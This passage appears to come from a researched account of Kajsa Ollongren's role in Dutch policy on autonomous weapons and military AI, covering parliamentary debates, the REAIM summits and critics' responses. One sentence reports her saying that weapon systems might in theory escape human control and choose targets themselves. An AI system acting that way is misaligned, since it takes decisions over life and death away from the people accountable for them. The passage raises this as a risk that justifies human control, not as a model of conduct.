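Four members of parliament debated the response with Hoekstra and Ollongren on 5 October 2022, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2022). Two of them, Jasper van Dijk of the Socialist Party and Belhaj of D66, thought the cabinet too timid. They objected to its choice of forum, the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where countries decide by consensus, so Russia can block a treaty by itself. They wanted the Netherlands to start separate negotiations with willing countries.

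The other two feared that the Netherlands would limit its own options. Derk Boswijk, a Christian Democrat, would accept a treaty only together with NATO. Peter Valstar of the VVD thought it wrong to ban weapons out of supposed moral superiority and then expect the Americans to use them to defend the Netherlands. He also demanded a way to verify that opponents kept to the rules.

Hoekstra, who did most of the talking about a treaty, argued that a ban made sense only if almost every country joined and others could check compliance. When Van Dijk asked Ollongren about a ban, she said she fully agreed with Hoekstra's answer. She spoke more about what the armed forces would buy and use. In her view, the Netherlands had no autonomous weapons, and the Goalkeeper did not count as one because its crew decides where it points and whether it may fire automatically, and can stop it. She wanted human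 control required from the research stage, followed by a legal review at purchase and training for the soldiers who would use the weapon.

Van Dijk also asked her about an article by two campaigners from the Dutch peace organisation PAX, who had called for limits while there was still time. Ollongren replied that the law of war protects civilians and that any new weapon would have to meet the test of meaningful human control. She added that failing to invest in the technology was itself a security risk. Her reply addressed the charge of recklessness better than it addressed the demand for a treaty.

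Belhaj did get one practical result. She had asked the cabinet to report the use of partially autonomous weapons in its letters informing parliament about military missions abroad. Ollongren was sympathetic but promised only to look into it. In January 2023 she and Hoekstra agreed to mention such weapons in those letters whenever the cabinet decided to deploy them.

The argument about the forum continued in April 2023, when Alexander Hammelburg asked why the government had not used its summit to commit countries to a ban (Hammelburg, Hoekstra and Ollongren, 2023, *Vragen van het lid Hammelburg (D66) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken*). The ministers answered that they had chosen a broader approach, that few countries wanted negotiations outside the CCW, and that a treaty without the military powers might not work. They pointed to a joint statement on autonomous weapons that the Netherlands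 had signed with about 70 countries at the UN in the autumn of 2022.

The campaign group PAX replied in its *Policy brief autonome wapens* (2023) that a treaty was feasible. It cited the German and Belgian coalition agreements and statements by ministers from Finland, Austria, Switzerland and Sweden. Its best point is that the Netherlands had warmly supported earlier weapons treaties after initial doubts. The Netherlands joined the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions even though the United States, Russia and China never did. Still, the cabinet had a reason to treat autonomous weapons differently, because it expected them to matter much more in a war between major powers.

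### From human control to human judgement

The cabinet changed its wording between January and June 2023. On 26 January, in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2023), Hoekstra and Ollongren called meaningful human control essential. In another *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2023), sent on 23 June, they omitted the phrase and wrote that human judgement must be preserved when such weapons are used.

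| Date | Document | Signed by | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 June 2022 | Response to the councils | Hoekstra and Ollongren | Meaningful human control, which is really about human judgement |
| 26 January 2023 | Letter before the summit | Hoekstra and Ollongren | Meaningful human control |
| 11 April 2023 | Answers to Hammelburg | Hoekstra and Ollongren | Human judgement as the core aim; no international agreement on what meaningful human control means |
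| 8 June 2023 | Letter with the AI strategy | Ollongren and Van der Maat | Meaningful human control |
| 23 June 2023 | Letter after the summit | Hoekstra and Ollongren | Human judgement |

Neither minister explained the change. The nearest thing to a reason is the statement in the April answers, which they cited in a June footnote, that countries could not agree on what "meaningful human control" meant. "Human judgement" was also closer to the language of the United States, whose policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Dutch may have wanted a term that more governments would accept, though nobody said so.

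Human judgement and human control are not quite the same. A commander can use judgement in launching a weapon that nobody can call back, whereas control suggests that someone still can. In 2022 the ministers had argued that human control was necessary to preserve human judgement. A year later they still mentioned judgement but no longer mentioned control. But Ollongren had put her name to the older wording on control only two weeks before the June letter, so the change was probably in diplomatic language and not in policy.

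## What was her part in the 2023 summit on military AI, and what followed?

Ollongren co-hosted the summit in The Hague in February 2023. It originated in a parliamentary motion from April 2019, when she was still Minister of the Interior. The Foreign Ministry turned the motion into a plan for a conference on AI before she moved to Defence, and led most of the preparations afterwards.

### From a motion on new weapons to a conference on AI

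In early 2019 the United States and Russia announced that they were abandoning the INF treaty, the 1987 agreement that banned their land-based medium-range missiles. Members of parliament debated the news on 24 April and submitted several motions, listed in the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties* (2019). Sven Koopmans of the VVD submitted one with seven members from other parties, including D66. Without mentioning AI, Koopmans, Van Helvert and colleagues (2019) warned in *Motie van het lid Koopmans c.s* that new technology would produce weapons that were cheap, easy to make and able to kill on an unprecedented scale, and that existing non-proliferation treaties did not cover them. They asked the government to push for a treaty or other binding international rules on such weapons.

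That September the cabinet promised the Tweede Kamer an international conference within the coming year. The plan seems to have slipped, because in October 2021 Foreign Minister Ben Knapen announced a conference for late 2022 (Dutch government, *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*, 2021). Knapen narrowed the subject to AI, which he considered one of the most disruptive military technologies. The motion had called for binding rules, but Knapen aimed only for "a concrete step" towards agreements on norms, based on existing international law. He stressed that the Netherlands should keep its technological edge and that Dutch companies needed a level playing field. As a caretaker minister, he left the final decision on the conference's goals to the next cabinet.

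Press reports often got the summit's origins wrong. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) traced the summit to a 2021 motion for a treaty on autonomous weapons, and Courthouse News traced it to a letter parliament sent in 2021. Both were probably referring to Knapen's letter.

### How the two ministries shared the work

Hoekstra and Ollongren took over the plan in 2022. In their letter of 8 July to the Tweede Kamer, they moved the conference to early 2023 and said they wanted it to produce a joint international agenda on responsible military AI, backed by as many countries as possible. They were already discussing the outcome with 17 countries. The conference would deal with the use of force and the decisions that lead up to it, so it would cover software that helps commanders decide as well as weapons. But they did not intend to make decisions on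 autonomous weapons there, because they wanted to leave those to the UN talks.

The two ministers also wrote that their ministries were working together to ensure a balance between addressing the risks of AI and recognising that Defence needed it and would benefit from it. In January 2023 they told the Tweede Kamer that the work consisted of putting the risks on the international agenda and promoting responsible development and use. They did not say which ministry did which part.

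The Foreign Ministry was clearly in charge of the summit. Its concept note from the autumn of 2022, *International Conference on Responsible Military Development, Deployment and Use of AI* (2022), gave a ministry email address as the contact. Hoekstra announced the summit at the UN General Assembly that September, according to the Dutch government's *The Netherlands to host international summit on artificial intelligence* (2022). The government's official summit page, *About REAIM 2023*, lists Hoekstra as the host, "in close cooperation with the Ministry of Defence".

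Hoekstra told the Tweede Kamer in October 2022 that, as far as he could tell, people in his ministry had been thinking about the idea for the conference before he arrived. In the same debate, Van Dijk and Belhaj asked him to put autonomous weapons on the agenda and use the conference to work towards a treaty. He promised to consider how the two subjects could be combined, but warned that the conference would not come close to solving the problem.

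Ollongren's ministry held a workshop for experts before the summit, and the participants wrote a book, *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*. She and Hoekstra presented the summit as a first step towards some aims of her 2022 white paper, such as reacting faster to threats and working more closely with companies and research institutes.

### Two days in The Hague

The first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) took place on 15 and 16 February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. Hoekstra and Ollongren later told the Tweede Kamer that about 2,000 people from more than 100 countries attended, including 80 government delegations. The summit's Twitter account put the number at 2,500, according to Gizmodo's *Over 2,500 people attended REAIM, the first-of-its-kind international AI weapons summit*.

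The programme had three themes. The first was what AI is and how it works, including bias in data and whether people can explain a system's output. The second was the benefits and dilemmas of its use by armed forces. The third was governance, meaning which rules already applied and what governments, companies and researchers could add to them. A fictional film, shown in instalments, led into the plenary discussions. Outside organisations ran most of the more than 45 smaller sessions, on subjects such as drone swarms, AI in the command of nuclear weapons, and autonomous weapons, although the last of these was not among the matters for ministers to decide.

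Hoekstra was by far the more visible of the two Dutch ministers. In his *Speech Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the opening of the REAIM Summit* (2023), he read out three sentences about the need for international guidelines, then revealed that ChatGPT had written them. The next day, in his *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit Ministerial Round Table* (2023), he compared the moment to 1995, when countries banned blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them. He was more cautious by the end of that day, saying in his *Speech by Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event* (2023) that the participants had learned that their work differed from traditional arms control and was "much more about risk management". His earlier comparison was too ambitious, because the laser protocol is a ban and the summit was not designed to produce one.

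Ollongren's part is harder to reconstruct. A month before the summit, the Dutch government's *Rijkgevuld programma internationale top over artificial intelligence* (2023) announced that both ministers would host the plenary opening, but their report to the Tweede Kamer describes only Hoekstra's speech there. The report says in one sentence that Ollongren spoke at the closing session, where she endorsed the result and emphasised how important AI was for an effective and relevant defence organisation. This is the fullest written account of her remarks. The government published three of Hoekstra's speeches but does not seem to have published hers, although the plenary sessions went out on YouTube. She does not appear in the official summary film, the Dutch government's *Wrap up video REAIM Conference 15-16 february 2023* (2023), in which General Onno Eichelsheim, the chief of defence, speaks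 for the Dutch armed forces.

### The Call to Action

The summit ended with a non-binding statement of 25 points, the Dutch government's *REAIM Call to Action* (2023). In the first 16 points, the endorsing states set out what they recognised about military AI:

- People must remain responsible and accountable for decisions when armed forces use AI.
- AI needs safeguards and human oversight, "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities".
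- Armed forces that adopt AI too late may be at a disadvantage, and those that adopt it too early, without enough testing, may cause harm by accident.
- Soldiers who use AI should understand its limits, including biased data.
- Data protection and quality control should begin when a system is designed.

The last nine points contain the calls for action. Under these, states should write national strategies, train people and share what they learn. Researchers should study how people and machines work together, and companies should share good practice as far as security and trade secrets allow.

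Almost any government could accept this. The endorsing states did not mention autonomous weapons, a treaty or human control, and they do not have to report on what they have done. The clause about human limitations can mean either that a hurried operator needs better safeguards or that nobody should expect much oversight when there is little time.

Accounts differ on how many states endorsed the text. Hoekstra said "more than 60" in his closing speech, and the press repeated it. A month later, *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023), published by GCSP, a security institute in Geneva, put the number at 57. Hoekstra and Ollongren wrote "almost 60" in April, in their answers to Hammelburg, and "more than 50" in June, when they referred parliament to an online list. The last three figures are compatible with each other but not with the first, which was probably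 a provisional total that included some governments that never confirmed.

The endorsing states included the United States, China and every other permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. About 20 of the governments that attended had not signed by the end of the summit, according to Courthouse News. iTnews Asia's *Nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI* reported that Israel took part but did not sign.

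### Ollongren's case for military AI

When the summit closed, the Dutch government published a short statement by each minister. Ollongren called AI "of crucial importance to the armed forces of the future". She expected it to simplify operations and logistics and to allow faster, better-informed decisions. This would protect Dutch troops and limit harm and casualties "to the greatest extent possible".

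Her two conditions were that the right "frameworks and legislation" be in place and that the Netherlands keep working with the EU, NATO, NGOs, researchers and companies to make sure it used AI responsibly. She did not specify what the legislation should contain, which was the point that most needed explaining because the planned European regulation would not cover purely military AI.

Ollongren did not mention any risks, such as errors, bias, escalation, unclear responsibility or loss of human control, although all of these had come up in the summit's own documents. She presented speed purely as an advantage, even though a day earlier Hoekstra had quoted Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt's warning that the urge to act first might overwhelm the need to act wisely. Her claim about casualties is plausible where AI helps soldiers identify a target correctly, but if commanders use the extra speed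 and precision to attack more targets, the total harm may rise.

She had acknowledged the risks in the October debate, telling the Tweede Kamer that opponents could hack autonomous weapons and that the weapons could fail technically. In theory, she added, systems might escape human control and decide for themselves whom to attack. That technology did not exist yet, but people were working on it. She saw these risks as a reason to insist on meaningful human control, and said that joint research within NATO already had to guarantee it.

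She was also more specific about the benefits in that debate, mentioning sea mine clearance, robots that carry supplies, and surgical robots that could treat wounded soldiers. She also discussed advice from her ministry's committee on loitering munitions, weapons that circle over an area until they find a target. The committee had distinguished those that attack only on a person's order, those that select a target themselves but that a person may still be able to stop, and those that attack without any such check. It had fewer legal and ethical objections to the first kind. Ollongren called this useful and said the ministry would take it into account, but she did not rule out the other two.

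The October debate is better evidence of her views than the statement, because she had to answer critical questions and objections. Officials often draft ministers' quotations for press releases, and this one fits the division of labour between the ministries, in which Hoekstra warned of the risks and Ollongren explained why the armed forces needed AI. Still, being defence minister did not oblige her to omit the risks. Her successor, Ruben Brekelmans of the VVD, listed misidentified targets, hacking, bias and unclear accountability at the 2026 summit, although he had a whole speech rather than a paragraph. In *Toespraak minister Brekelmans bij Roundtable REAIM*, Brekelmans (2026) called it "unacceptable" to leave life-or-death decisions to machines without proper human control.

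### The critics and the ministers' reply

Campaigners had wanted a step towards binding law, and Amnesty International asked people at the summit to sign a petition against killer robots. Gizmodo's *Stop Killer Robot calls the Pentagon’s directive ‘the most backwards position’* reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots found the Call to Action "vague and incoherent". The group was harsher about a separate US declaration on military AI, presented the same day, which it considered an attempt to undermine a treaty.

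Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, told Courthouse News that the text had no enforcement mechanism and that its extra language "further obscures a way toward a legally binding instrument". She is right about enforcement. Her second claim is harder to prove, since the UN talks had been stuck for years before the summit, but a government that wants to avoid a treaty can point to a statement like this as evidence that it is doing something. Lauren Sanders of the University of Queensland was less convinced that a treaty was the answer. She said that the technology changes faster than countries can update treaties, and that technology with both civilian and military uses is hard to regulate. She gave the example of a Japanese system for sorting pastries that developers adapted within a few years to recognise cancer cells.

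Hoekstra and Ollongren replied in their letter to the Tweede Kamer of 23 June 2023, calling the Call to Action an important first step. They argued that effective regulation would require a broad international dialogue, and regarded the support of the United States and China, "the two most important players", as proof that the summit had started one. They wrote that the summit was not a substitute for the UN talks on autonomous weapons because it dealt with military AI as a whole. The Netherlands would pay for regional training courses for government officials and keep talking to countries that had not signed.

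The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs had drafted this letter. In an internal note of 21 April, *Resultaten REAIM en afronding Motie Koopmans* (2023) ("Results of REAIM and completion of the Koopmans motion"), its officials asked Hoekstra to approve the letter and sign it together with Ollongren. They added that binding agreements make sense only if enough countries support them. As the note's title indicates, they regarded parliament's request as fulfilled. That was a generous view, because although Koopmans and his colleagues had asked the government to promote binding rules, not to deliver them by itself, the summit's only agreed text was voluntary and committed no one to negotiate.

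### Seoul, A Coruña and the United Nations

South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul in September 2024, two months after Ollongren left office. The Netherlands was again a co-host. Nearly 60 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action", which includes a call for human involvement in all decisions about nuclear weapons, according to Computing's *China refuses to sign agreement on AI control of nuclear weapons*. China took part but did not endorse it.

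At the 2023 summit, the Dutch government also announced a Global Commission (GC REAIM), an international group of experts to advise on rules for military AI. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) ran its secretariat at the Foreign Ministry's request. The commission met in Washington, Stellenbosch, Abu Dhabi and The Hague, among other places, and finished its work in September 2025 with a report called *Responsible by Design*. The report covers what "responsible" military AI means, what to consider at each stage from design to use, and which forms of governance could help.

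Five of them presented the report at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Governments referred to the report in the closing document, "Pathways to Action", and HCSS (2026) regards this as evidence that the commission contributed directly to policy. The reference is modest evidence of that, and HCSS was describing the results of its own work. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 endorsing states, including the Netherlands, South Korea, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Ukraine, but not the United States or China.

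| Summit | Closing document | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | Nearly 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

At A Coruña, Brekelmans declared the process "alive, growing stronger, and here to stay", but the numbers do not show it growing stronger. It is normal for countries to drop out as a text becomes more specific. However, Hoekstra and Ollongren had defended a weak text by arguing that it brought in the two leading military powers, and three years later neither power endorsed the new text.

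The process has had more success at the UN. The General Assembly adopted its first resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025. The Netherlands and South Korea jointly proposed the first, and Brekelmans presented the resolutions as a result of the momentum since The Hague. They are not binding either, but they give every UN member a say, including those that stayed away from the summits.

The talks on autonomous weapons have continued separately. In September 2026, 76 states supported moving to negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Of these, 70 belong to the CCW, a majority of its members. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a single country can still block a treaty there, as Van Dijk warned in 2022.

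### After the Ministry of Defence

After leaving the cabinet in July 2024, Ollongren joined Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs. In June 2025 she became the EU's Special Representative for Human Rights, a diplomatic post that promotes the EU's human rights policy in its dealings with other countries. She had also approached AI through human rights in 2019, when she was a minister.

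On 24 June 2026 Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, named Ollongren secretary-general of the EEAS. *EU diplomatic service announces new top posts with strong defence focus* (Euronews, 2026) names Matti Maasikas and David Cvach as her deputies. Cvach, previously France's ambassador to NATO, is responsible for defence and security. An EU official told Reuters, in the report carried by The Straits Times, that the appointments would strengthen cooperation with NATO, whose secretary-general is Rutte, her former prime minister. Ollongren has run the EEAS since 1 September. It also speaks for the EU in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, but the member states have to agree on what it may say.
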